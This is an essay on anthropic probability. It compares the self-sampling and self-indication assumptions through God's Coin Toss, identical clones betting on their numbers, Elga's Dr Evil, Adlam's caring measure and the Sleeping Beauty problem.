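# Anthropic probability from a single observer's experience: can we compare how typical different experiences are?

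## What one observer can know, and the rules proposed for it

Anthropic probability is the study of how to reason from evidence that an observer has only because she exists to have it. A net that lets through every fish under six inches brings up only larger ones, so the catch can't show how small the fish in the pond get. Observers' evidence is filtered in a similar way, because they can only find themselves in places where observers can live. People would find that intelligent life arose on their planet whether it arises on most Earth-like planets or on one in a trillion, so long as it arises somewhere. In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) calls biases of this kind observation selection effects.

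The subject becomes controversial when an observer asks how common her own situation is. She has a single experience to reason from and cannot step outside the universe to count how many others have one like it. Physicists meet the problem when a theory implies a universe so large that it contains many exact duplicates of the physicist testing it. Philosophers meet it in thought experiments about copies, amnesia and human extinction. Two rules dominate the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she takes her own existence to favour possibilities that contain more observers in her situation.

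### A sample of one

Both rules extend ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The prior is the credence someone has in a theory before a piece of evidence arrives, and the likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the theory is true. Under Bayes' rule, the new credence in a theory is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

Suppose an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with a prior of 1/2 for each. Someone draws one ball, and it is number 7. That draw has probability 1/10 if there are ten balls and 1/1,000,000 if there are a million, so the credence that there are ten rises from 50% to 99.999%. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected to anthropic arguments, arguing that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small. Bostrom replied that, as in the urn case, a single observation can make even the least likely hypothesis nearly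 certain if the observation is improbable enough under all the others.

So the problem is how the sample was selected, not its size. The likelihood of 1/10 came from a known procedure, drawing from an urn in which every ball had the same chance. No one drew an observer from the set of all observers in this way. The astrophysicist Richard Gott wrote in 1993 that an observer's location among intelligent observers is "picked at random", and Bostrom asked in reply who or what did the picking. One could imagine God throwing darts at a map of the universe and creating a person wherever a dart lands, but there is no evidence of any such mechanism. Bostrom's answer is that an observer reasons "as if" someone had drawn her at random, without claiming that anyone did. *Typicality Defended* (2007) takes the same position and draws a comparison with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.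 In that interpretation, every branch is real and nothing selects one of them, yet it may still be legitimate to reason with probabilities for finding oneself in a particular branch.

Bostrom defends reasoning "as if" one were a random sample mainly with the example of a dungeon of one hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. He argues that a prisoner who knows only this should have a credence of 90% that her cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, whereas about fifty would win by flipping coins. He admits that this argument is incomplete. A list telling each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could produce a hundred winners, but nobody thinks it rational to follow such a list, because no prisoner could tell the right list from the countless wrong ones. His better argument is that if all the prisoners share one credence, then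 at any value other than 90% an outsider could offer them bets on which they are certain to lose as a group. This holds however the prisoners got there, even if they have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe.

I think most readers will grant the dungeon. It is also the easy case, since everyone knows how many prisoners there are.

### Probabilities from outside and from inside

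Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, consider an ideal cosmological theory that lists the possible universes, describes each in complete detail and gives each a probability. These are third-person probabilities, suited to a spectator who could see the whole universe from outside. An experimenter needs first-person probabilities, for what she herself is or will experience, and the list does not supply them. Even if she knew which universe was real, it might contain many people who match her in every respect she can check.

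She lacks an odd kind of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with David Lewis's thought experiment about two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. John Perry gives an everyday example. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe that he was the one making it.

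Lewis proposed to represent such beliefs with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one person marked as "me" and one time marked as "now". A self-locating credence is spread over centred worlds, while the credences of the spectator outside can be spread over possible worlds with no person or time marked.

An observer trying to find her own centre can use only what she has in mind at the time. The unit is therefore usually an observer-moment, which is one observer during one brief stretch of time. Azhar and colleagues prefer "observer-instant", which is one observer at a single point in time. Her subjective state is what she believes at that moment about herself and her surroundings. This has to include false beliefs, because she cannot check all her beliefs from the inside. A brain in a vat with the same beliefs would be in the same subjective state.

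The probability a person should assign can depend on her own situation, as in an example by Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin that Azhar and colleagues retell. A universe contains equally many large and small civilisations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of her own civilisation. An astronomer should give probability 1/2 to living in a large one, because half the astronomers do. An ordinary citizen should think a large one more likely, because most citizens live in large ones.

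In that universe the large and small civilisations all exist together, and counting people causes no problem. *How to Select Observers* (2020) makes the same point with prisoners in cellblocks. If small and large blocks are equally probable and large blocks hold, say, five times as many prisoners, a prisoner who knows nothing else is five times as likely to be in a large block. The paper derives this weighting from SSA, without SIA. The two rules give different answers when only one of the possibilities exists.

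### Where the two assumptions came from

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced the anthropic principle in 1974, building on hints by the physicist Robert Dicke. According to the principle, observers must expect to find the conditions that their own presence requires. This rules out some observations but leaves open how probable the rest are. Carter also conceived the doomsday argument, in which a person's early place in the order of human births counts as evidence that humanity will end sooner than she would otherwise have thought. The philosopher John Leslie published the best-known defence of the argument in 1996.

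One of Leslie's supporting examples comes close to stating SSA. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand others receive them in a much later century. A recipient who does not know her century should bet on the later one, since if every recipient did so, five thousand would win and three would lose. Bostrom (2000) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, that Leslie never turned this into a general rule. Bostrom does so there, with the random sample drawn from the set of all observers. His 2002 book draws it from the observers in one's "reference class", and people usually quote the book's wording. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* describes SSA as Copernican in spirit because it makes statistics with observers no different in kind from statistics with balls in an urn.

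SIA grew out of resistance to the doomsday argument. Dennis Dieks published an objection in 1992, and Bostrom credits him with a result that others later proved or rediscovered. The result is that if we know what proportion of civilisations are large, we are more likely to belong to a large one, since most people do, and this exactly cancels the doomsday shift. Bostrom gave the general idea its name and wording, then argued against it. He named both rules but accepted only SSA, which may explain why SIA looked like a mistake when it entered the literature.

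### The two rules as formulas

Take a possible world w. Let P(w) be its ordinary probability, before the observer makes any allowance for her own place in it. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w who are in exactly her subjective state, and N(w) the number in w who belong to her reference class. The two rules give each world a weight:

- SSA: P(w) × n(w) / N(w)
- SIA: P(w) × n(w)

Dividing a world's weight by the sum of the weights over all worlds gives the observer's credence in that world. Under both rules, she then divides that credence equally among the n(w) observers in the world whom she cannot tell apart from herself. Philosophers call this last step the indifference principle.

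The fraction in the SSA formula is a likelihood, the chance that a random member of the reference class would be in her state. SSA is therefore Bayes' rule with a fraction of observers in place of the urn's fraction of balls. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes SSA as keeping the standard probabilities for the worlds, then treating the observer as randomly placed among the members of her reference class within each world. SIA drops the denominator, so it uses the number of observers in her state instead of the fraction.

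If N(w) is the same in every world, the denominator makes no difference and the rules agree, as in another of Leslie's examples. A plan provides for three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in a later century. You are one of these people and female, and before considering your sex you thought it equally likely that the large group was male or female. There are 5,003 people either way, of whom either 3 or 5,000 are women. Under both rules, your credence that the large group is female should be 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%.

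Bostrom first presented SIA as an addition to SSA, though later writers mostly treat it as a rival. Both versions give the same formula. Weighting each world by N(w), because more observers make your existence likelier, and then applying SSA gives P(w) × N(w) × n(w)/N(w), which simplifies to P(w) × n(w). Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proves that the answer is the same for any reference class broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you observed. He calls both assumptions ad hoc and proposes conditioning instead on the fact that somebody with all your memories exists.

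Under SSA alone, the results depend on the choice of reference class. This is its best-known weakness and is most visible in the doomsday argument. The narrowest class contains only observers in exactly my state. Then N(w) equals n(w), so the fraction n(w)/N(w) is 1 in every world that contains at least one such observer. SSA with this class therefore changes P(w) only by removing the worlds where nobody is in my state and rescaling the rest.

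Azhar and colleagues discuss this last rule as a competitor to their own and give an example where the two differ. A theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one person in your subjective state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two people in that state, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. If the universes keep their probabilities, your risk is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Azhar and colleagues instead weight each universe by its probability times the number of people in your state, which gives weights of 1/3 and 4/3. People about to have a heart attack account for 1 out of the total of 5/3, so your risk is 3/5.

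That weighting, P(w) × n(w), looks just like SIA. Azhar and colleagues say that using it does not commit them to SIA, because they apply it only among the universes that a single theory allows. They leave the priors of rival theories unchanged, so a theory does not become more probable just because it predicts more observers.

### God's Coin Toss

All these rules can be applied to a thought experiment in Bostrom's dissertation. God tosses a fair coin. On tails he creates one man, with a black beard. On heads he creates two, one with a black beard and one with a red. You find that your beard is black. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? His 2002 book replaces God with a machine called the incubator and adds an earlier stage in the dark, when no one yet knows the colour of his beard.

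Larger numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose heads creates one person, in room 1, and tails creates a hundred people, one in each of rooms 1 to 100. Everyone knows the set-up, and the rooms look alike from inside. You wake in one of them. Later you open the door and see the number 1 on it.

There are 101 centred worlds here: heads with room 1, and tails with each of the hundred rooms. Under SSA, with everyone God creates in the reference class, heads keeps its probability of 1/2 and each of the hundred tails rooms gets 1/200. Under SIA, all 101 centred worlds get the same credence, so heads has 1/101. An observer who then sees the number 1 on the door can rule out rooms 2 to 100. Under SSA, this leaves 1/2 for heads against 1/200 for tails, a ratio of 100 to 1. Under SIA, the two remaining centred worlds are equally likely.

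| Rule | Credence in heads before seeing the number | Credence in heads after seeing "room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| SSA, narrowest class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying at 1/2, as in the last row, is appealing because the coin is fair, but Bostrom argues that it is incoherent, and I find his argument convincing. Before you open the door, you know that any number from 2 to 100 would prove tails. If most of the possible discoveries would make you certain of tails, the remaining one has to lower your credence in tails. If you start at 1/2 and treat the rooms on tails as equally likely, you have a 99/200 chance of finding a number other than 1, which would reduce your credence in heads to zero. If you also plan to stay at 1/2 on finding room 1, you can work out in advance that your credence in heads will average about 1/4 after you look,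 so it should not be 1/2 now.

So your credence in heads has to change when you learn your room number, and the rules differ over where it starts. Both have uncomfortable results. Under SSA, you end up 99% sure that a fair coin landed heads, because you have learned that you are in a room that would have been occupied either way. Under SIA, you are 99% sure of tails before you have learned anything except that you are awake in a room. Bostrom took SSA as his working answer in both works, and later replaced it with the strong self-sampling assumption, a version based on observer-moments.

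The SSA figure also depends on who else would be in the reference class. If tails meant that rooms 2 to 100 held rocks, you would be the only member, and finding yourself in room 1 would leave your credence at 1/2.

The approach of Azhar and colleagues gives strangely different answers in two cases with the same evidence and odds. If the coin toss is a chance event within one theory, you weight the outcomes by the number of people, and the evidence moves your credence in heads from 1/101 to 1/2, as under SIA. If there are instead two theories, each with prior 1/2, on which God always creates one person or always creates a hundred, you don't weight them by the number of people. The evidence then moves your credence in the one-person theory from 1/2 to 100/101, as under SSA. The distinction looks fragile to me, since anyone can merge two theories into one by adding a coin toss that decides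 between them.

### What could settle it

The natural way to test a probability is to repeat the experiment. If God tosses the coin a thousand times, about 500 heads produce 500 people and about 500 tails produce 50,000. About 1 in 101 of all these people exists because the coin landed heads, as does about half of those who read "room 1" on the door. These are the probabilities SIA gives. Azhar and colleagues define first-person probability similarly. They imagine an endless list of universes generated by the theory and take the fraction of people in your subjective state for whom a statement is true.

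A defender of SSA need not be persuaded by this argument. In the repeated experiment all 50,500 people exist, so they can all belong to one reference class, and SSA then also gives about 1/101. The original story has only one toss and either one person or a hundred. The two sides disagree about whether to count people who would have existed in other runs.

Scoring the guesses runs into the same difficulty. Azhar and colleagues defend their principle partly by arguing that, if the theory is correct, the principle gives the largest expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Suppose everyone in the dark guesses tails. If we count people over many tosses, 100 out of every 101 guesses are right. If we count tosses, the guess is right half the time, and heads would have done equally well. Choosing which score matters already means deciding how much weight a populous world should have.

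Every puzzle of this kind therefore raises three questions. Are we comparing persons, moments, or experiences of possibly different sorts? How should we weight each of them, both within one world and across worlds that cannot all exist? Could anything an observer might see, or any score she might keep, show that the weighting was right? In God's Coin Toss the people are alike except for their room numbers and each counts once, so the only dispute is about weighting across worlds that do not exist together. When the people are exact copies in a single world, even that dispute disappears, leaving only the indifference principle.

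## Five identical copies guessing their number

Azhar and colleagues test the indifference principle with a thought experiment about cloning. Experimenters put a man to sleep, make five clones of him and kill the original. The clones wake in identical rooms numbered 1 to 5 in the order the clones were made, so each clone's room number is his creation number. Each clone also has a random number from 1 to 5. To assign these, the experimenters list all 120 orderings of the five numbers and roll a fair 120-sided die to choose one. The clones know the whole procedure but can't see either of their numbers. How confident should a clone be that his creation number is 5, and how confident that his random number is 5?

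For the random number, the probability is 1/5. The creation number is harder because it involves no random draw. The clone in room 3 is the one the experimenters made third. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki say that reasoning as if there had been a draw is a "selection fallacy", and the clone thought experiment is a response to that charge. Azhar and colleagues argue that the probability for the creation number is also 1/5, because they see no relevant difference between the two cases.

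### A hundred rounds of betting

Suppose each clone can bet on his creation number or his random number, winning $10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. If all five bet that their creation number is 5, one wins, four lose, and together they gain $6. The same is true if they all bet that their random number is 5.

The experimenters then make five clones of each clone, destroy the clones they copied, and repeat this until, after 100 rounds, there are 5<sup>100</sup> clones who each remember a hundred bets as their own. A clone comes out ahead if he guessed right at least ten times, since ten wins bring in $100 against $90 of losses. By the binomial formula, 99.77% of the clones come out ahead, again for both numbers.

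Azhar and colleagues add a variant in which the clones get their results under the labels X and Y, without learning which is the creation number. At the end, every possible sequence of a hundred creation numbers belongs to exactly one clone, and so does every possible sequence of random numbers. Even if all the clones pooled their records, they could not tell which list was which.

The two numbers still differ in what justifies the 1/5. Suppose a clone is, for no good reason, 60% confident that he is in room 1 and 10% confident of each of the other rooms. His credence that his random number is 5 should still be 1/5, because the die gives every room the same chance of a 5, however he weights the rooms. But the die has no bearing on his creation number, so his credence that it is 5 is 10%.

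Repetition does not remove this difference. A clone who gives room 5 a credence of only 5% in every round can agree that 99.77% of clones who always bet on 5 will end up ahead, and still calculate his own chance of being among them at about 3%. His arithmetic is correct, but he weights the 5<sup>100</sup> histories unequally, so an argument against him must justify weighting them equally.

### Why count winners?

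These bets build on a simpler example in Vilenkin's *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011). You arrive at a meeting of the Royal Society where the organisers put a white or a black hat on every guest and have removed the mirrors. You can see that 80% of the people around you have white hats, and to register you must bet £100 on the colour of your own. As in Bostrom's dungeon, guests do better by betting with the majority, which wins for 80% of them, than by tossing a coin, which wins for about half. Vilenkin and Jaume Garriga had used the same argument in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) to defend the assumption that one is typical, writing that it "simply improves the odds". More information can improve the odds further. For example, a woman who notices that most of the women have black hats should bet on black.

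Azhar and colleagues extend this to twenty conferences and report that 99.7% of guests who always bet on the majority colour make a profit. That figure depends on the organisers handing out the hats independently each time. Vilenkin allows that they may follow a system, such as height. If they give black hats to the tallest fifth at every conference, the same people lose all twenty bets. The clones avoid this problem because every sequence of rooms occurs exactly once.

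In a numerical example about scientific inference, many observers in the same subjective state measure a constant that has one value throughout the universe, using instruments with an error of 1%. Some assume they are typical, and about 95% of them get within 2% of the true value. Others assume they are atypical in a way that makes their readings tend to run 10% too high, and they correct for this. Only about three in a thousand trillion of them get within 2%. Their assumption is a weak alternative to typicality, since nobody has a reason to expect readings 10% too high. But the example does show that assuming an arbitrary bias gives poor estimates if every observer counts equally.

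In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), Feraz Azhar concluded that a theory on which we are atypical is a legitimate candidate, and that the evidence may support it better than a different theory on which we are typical. He and his colleagues now argue that allowing scientists to assume they are atypical would make empirical science nearly impossible. In a large enough universe almost any observation happens somewhere, so a scientist who can assume that she is one of the rare people who make it can rescue almost any theory. This is a good reason to want a rule about typicality, but it doesn't show that any such rule is correct.

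### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The best-known statement of the indifference principle comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. His *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a villain, Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, put the duplicate in a replica of the battlestation, and sent the duplicate the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Both Dr Evil and the duplicate remember growing up as Dr Evil. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is the original, and should therefore surrender.

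Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres have experiences that feel just the same. His principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Without the same-world condition, you would have to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to some other possible world in which you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd.

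"Feel just the same" is hard to apply when experiences differ by steps too small to notice. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, imagines a student named Dakota and her 999 duplicates in a thousand coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, and each cell looks the same as its neighbour. By the principle, each Dakota should give equal credence to neighbouring cells, and therefore to all the cells in the circle, even though she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson suggests counting two cells as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same cells. This changes nothing for identical rooms, but any principle that compares merely similar experiences will need a cutoff for how similar they must be.

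Elga also tries to derive equal credences from a weaker starting point. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man named Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. In one version, both people wake. In the other, called Coma, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes in Coma should keep a 10% credence in heads, since he would have woken with Al's memories either way.

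Now let *a* be the credence a person gives to being Al when both wake. He gives 0.1*a* to "heads, and I am Al" and 0.9(1 − *a*) to "tails, and I am the duplicate". If he then learns that one of these two is true, he is in the same position as someone waking in Coma, and his credence in heads becomes

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)].

This equals 10% only if *a* is 1/2. If he starts out 90% sure that he is Al, it comes to 50%.

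A critic can call this circular, because someone who is already 90% sure of being Al will think that waking in Coma is evidence for heads. But Elga's premise has some independent support, since exactly one person wakes in each run of Coma, and over many runs about a tenth of those people wake after heads. The weaker assumption is that what a person should believe in Coma determines what he should believe when both people wake.

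Elga is uneasy about the consequences of his principle. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that have his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr Evil with millions more that would be tortured if they did. The principle is still in use, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) repeats the worry that it favours situations with many duplicates of ourselves.

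### Not knowing the odds

Following the economist Frank Knight, Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and he thinks Elga has confused the two. A roulette player faces risk. She doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because someone wondering about it has no good reason for any exact probability. Weatherson thinks that treating something as a risk takes evidence, and a person who has no idea which copy he is has only his ignorance.

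Weatherson would represent such a person with a range of credences. For two copies, the range might run from 0.4 to 0.6 for each, or even from 0 to 1. Both possibilities get the same range, which keeps the symmetry without forcing both credences to be exactly 1/2. With five copies, the person's state is a set of probability assignments, and if the set includes one that leans towards room 1, it must include matching ones that lean towards each of the other rooms.

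He applies the same idea to Coma with an example about a horse race. Mack throws a die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about the six horses. Before the race, she gives a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. Then she hears that Mack has won, which means that the die landed on 2 exactly if horse 2 won. She has no idea how good horse 2 is, so her probability for the die having landed on 2 becomes vague. Al's probability for heads becomes vague in the same way once he knows that the coin landed heads exactly if he is Al.

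His other objection is that indifference fails for infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Indifference gives her zero credence in each number, though she is certain that she has one of them. He also makes every copy immortal and wipes its memory every fifty years, writing the serial number on its left leg and the number of wipes on its right, both in invisible ink. If she learns only that her left leg says 57, the right-hand number has 58 possible values that are no larger and infinitely many that are larger, so she should be sure it is larger. But by the same reasoning, if she learns only the right-hand number, she should be sure that the left-hand one is at least as large. Azhar and colleagues restrict their principle to finite universes and leave the infinite case open until someone finds a suitable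 measure, so this objection does not apply to the five clones.

Ranges create a practical problem for them. A bet on room 5 that wins $10 or loses $1 is worth taking if the clone's credence is above 1/11. If his range runs from 0 to 1, he has no clear reason to accept, even at odds of a million to one. A range from 0.15 to 0.25 would give him a reason, but then he would need to justify 0.15.

### Whose winnings?

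Weatherson's clone must at least treat the rooms alike. The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam drops even that requirement in *Against Self-Location* (2024). She argues that when copies in one world have exactly the same experiences, each may hold any consistent set of credences about which copy it is.

Adlam's argument begins with everyday uncertainty about location. A woman who wakes without an alarm doesn't know whether it is six or seven o'clock. She woke at only one time in each possible world, so the two answers belong to different worlds, and a doctor who knew her sleeping habits could assign the same probabilities from outside. Adlam calls this superficial self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is pure when all the candidates exist together in one world. An outsider who knows every fact about Dr Evil and the duplicate has no uncertainty left, and only the people involved can ask "which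 one am I?" Small details can change the type of uncertainty. If one copy has blue hair and the other green, and neither can see it, their uncertainty is pure. But if one of the dyes stings, the copy with sore eyes faces an ordinary question about which dye stings.

In superficial cases, Adlam says, good credences follow the process that determines the answer, such as the biology of sleep. In pure cases no such process exists, because nothing places a person in one copy rather than another. Adlam and the physicist and philosopher Jacob Barandes make the same point against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in *Against Many Worlds* (2026). They describe a jar in which 43 of 100 marbles are red. The fraction is 43%, but it becomes a probability only if someone picks a marble in a way that ignores colour. They compare a set of copies or branches to a dartboard that nobody is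 throwing darts at.

A defender can say, as Bostrom does, that no throw is necessary. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) offers a minimal reading of self-sampling on which, "before" you know the contents of your memories, you know only that they are one of the sets the universe produces. Equal probabilities then express a symmetry in what you know. Adlam replies that symmetries guide prediction only when they belong to the process that selects the outcome. Here the two sides disagree about what a probability is for, and neither has a premise the other must accept.

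She next considers repeated bets, which test someone's odds by following that person through many rounds. If we can pick out one copy by what happened to her in earlier rounds, and ask which room she is in now, the question is no longer purely about which one is "me". But in the hundred-round cloning experiment, the clone who was in rooms 3, 1 and 4 becomes five clones with that same past, and they occupy all five rooms in the next round. We therefore have no single person's results to observe until the end, when each clone must ask which of the 5<sup>100</sup> completed histories is his.

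Adlam concludes that a copy's betting odds can only reflect how much she cares about each copy's winnings. Suppose she wants the sum of c<sub>i</sub> × W<sub>i</sub> to be as large as possible, where W<sub>i</sub> is what copy *i* wins and c<sub>i</sub> is how much she cares about it. She will then bet exactly as if her credence in being copy *i* were c<sub>i</sub> divided by the total of all the c's. Adlam calls these weights a caring measure, a term she takes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Choosing the goal fixes the copy's odds, whereas someone who wants to win as much money as possible betting on a loaded die still has to throw it to learn the odds. Adlam's only restriction is that the weights can't be negative, since negative weights lead to bets on which every copy loses.

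She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Researchers make five copies of a sleeping woman, destroy the original and keep the copies in comas for a year. They give the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to her number, so that the copies wake with very different masses. Before learning anything about her body, each copy must bet on her own number. All five are in the same state of mind, so they all bet the same way.

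| What the copies want to maximise | Weight behind "1" | Weight behind "10" | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings, with each copy counting equally | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Winnings, with each copy counting by mass (if mass is proportional to number) | 2/18 | 10/18 | 10 |

Someone who thinks that more of a person is better could choose the goal in the bottom row, and Adlam sees nothing irrational in that. Her example has a flaw, though, because the researchers assign the numbers at random. This gives each body a 2/5 chance of a 1, just as the die does with the clones' random numbers. By her own distinction, the random assignment is a process that supports a credence of 2/5. The example works better if the researchers fix in advance which bed gets which number.

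The same reasoning applies to true belief, and so to Azhar and colleagues' argument that indifference makes the most observers right. Adlam responds to such arguments by asking for whom a method is supposed to work. If the answer is "for all the copies, equally", equal credences follow without any appeal to evidence. She wants anthropic conclusions to begin with a condition, such as "if you care equally about all your copies".

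### Choosing what to count

Adlam also attacks the principle with Bertrand's paradox, which arises because there is usually more than one way to divide up the possibilities before treating them as equal. Suppose a needle is dropped on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the chance that the needle crosses a crack is about 64%. If instead every distance the needle can span across the boards is equally likely, the chance is 50%. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer either division. The right answer depends on how people drop needles, and it changes if they aim at the cracks.

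The obvious way to divide credence among copies is one share per person, but we could also assign one share per kilogram. The philosopher David Builes defends a version of Elga's principle that specifies the division in advance. Adlam replies that even if we specified in advance that the sides of any die are equally likely, we would still be wrong about loaded dice.

This objection is weaker against five identical clones than against her own five copies. The clones have the same mass, brains and experiences, so dividing by person, by kilogram or by neuron gives each clone 1/5. To get another answer, someone would have to use the room numbers themselves, or something equally arbitrary. The objection is stronger when copies have the same experience but differ in some way they can't detect. Azhar and colleagues raise one such case. They say that if a subjective state can last for a longer or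 shorter time, it might be right to weight it by its duration, but they leave the question open. With that weighting, a clone whose brain ran at half speed could count double without feeling any different.

### What a majority is worth to one copy

It is hard to believe that numbers never matter. Suppose a thousand copies wake in closed rooms whose doors are all blue on the outside. Each copy can be certain that his door is blue. If 999 doors are blue and one is red, surely he should be almost certain. Adlam considers a similar argument about people and computer simulations. She answers that the certainty rests on a general fact, that nobody with these experiences is a simulation, and a single exception makes that fact false. So being certain when there are no exceptions doesn't justify being almost certain when there are a few. This explains why the all-blue case is special, but it also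 means that a copy who is 99% sure that his is the one red door makes no mistake, which few people will accept.

Her caring measure is hardest to apply to a copy who cares only about himself. The weights are supposed to describe how much a copy cares about the others. He doesn't care about them, but he still has to decide whether to bet.

A variant of Coma makes his problem sharper. Al and the duplicate both wake, and five minutes later the experimenters put one of them into a coma. They choose the duplicate if the coin landed heads and Al if it landed tails. Suppose that during those five minutes each is 90% sure that he is Al. Each will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on heads and is refunded if he goes into the coma. On both Adlam's view and Elga's, the one still awake after the five minutes has good reason to put heads at 10%, so he will sell the ticket for 10 cents.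 If he paid 50 cents, he has lost 40 cents however the coin landed, and the other copy has gained nothing. Any starting credence other than 1/2 exposes them to such a loss.

Adlam can reply in two ways. She holds that rationality does not require any particular way of revising purely self-locating credences, so she can deny that the copy was wrong to change his price. Alternatively, the copy can refuse to sell because he cares nine times as much about a dollar that goes to Al. His 90% was then a preference, as Adlam says such figures are, and not a belief about who he was. A selfish copy cannot give that reason, so he must start at 1/2 if he wants his prices to stay consistent as he learns more.

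## Sleeping Beauty: one awakening or two that feel the same

All five clones exist, so each of them only has to assign probabilities to the rooms. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the number of identical experiences depends on a coin toss. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

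The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the problem after learning of similar cases from Arnold Zuboff, and Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, made it famous. A quick argument from one camp, the halfers, is that Beauty gave heads a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and knew she would wake whatever happened, so she should still say 1/2. The other camp, the thirders, can reply that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads, so she should say 1/3. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, cites a review by the mathematician Peter Winkler, who thinks most philosophers are thirders.

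### Deriving the three answers

Elga's argument starts from the three situations Beauty could be in when she wakes: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). It does not depend on repeating the experiment.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. She would be in T1 or T2, which feel the same and belong to the same possible world. By the indifference principle she should then find them equally likely, so P(T1) = P(T2).
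2. The researchers will wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening instead of Sunday. Her credence on waking should be the same either way.
3. Suppose the toss comes on Monday evening and Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is now her credence that a fair coin will land heads when someone tosses it a few hours later, which is 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1).
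4. All three credences are equal and add up to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, because she was certain to wake, so P(H1) stays at 1/2. He accepted that T1 and T2 are equally likely, which gives each 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out T2, and her credence in heads becomes (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the toss comes on Monday evening, the researchers could let her toss the coin herself, and on Lewis's view she would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin she has not yet tossed will land heads.

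Double halfers want to avoid both surprises, so they answer 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Ordinary conditioning does not allow this, because if Beauty gives T2 any credence, ruling it out must raise her credence in heads. Some double halfers therefore change the rule. When Beauty learns something, she discards only the possible worlds that it contradicts and keeps the proportions among the rest. She wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning that it is Monday leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), Bostrom also rejects the standard halfer and thirder views and proposes a "hybrid" model, which he argues only appears to violate conditioning.

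| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday | Rule with the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 | SIA |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | SSA, with all Beauty's awakenings in the class |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | SSA, narrowest class |

The last column follows from the formulas for SSA and SIA, with awakenings as the observers. Under SIA, heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails 1/2 × 2. Under SSA, heads gets 1/2 × 1/1 and tails 1/2 × 2/2. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, only one awakening in each outcome matches what she knows, and the SSA weights become 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. The problem has the same structure as God's Coin Toss, with two rooms instead of a hundred. A double halfer who gives Tuesday a credence of 1/4 also has the problem of the narrowest class, since she can expect her credence in heads to average 3/8 after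 she learns the day.

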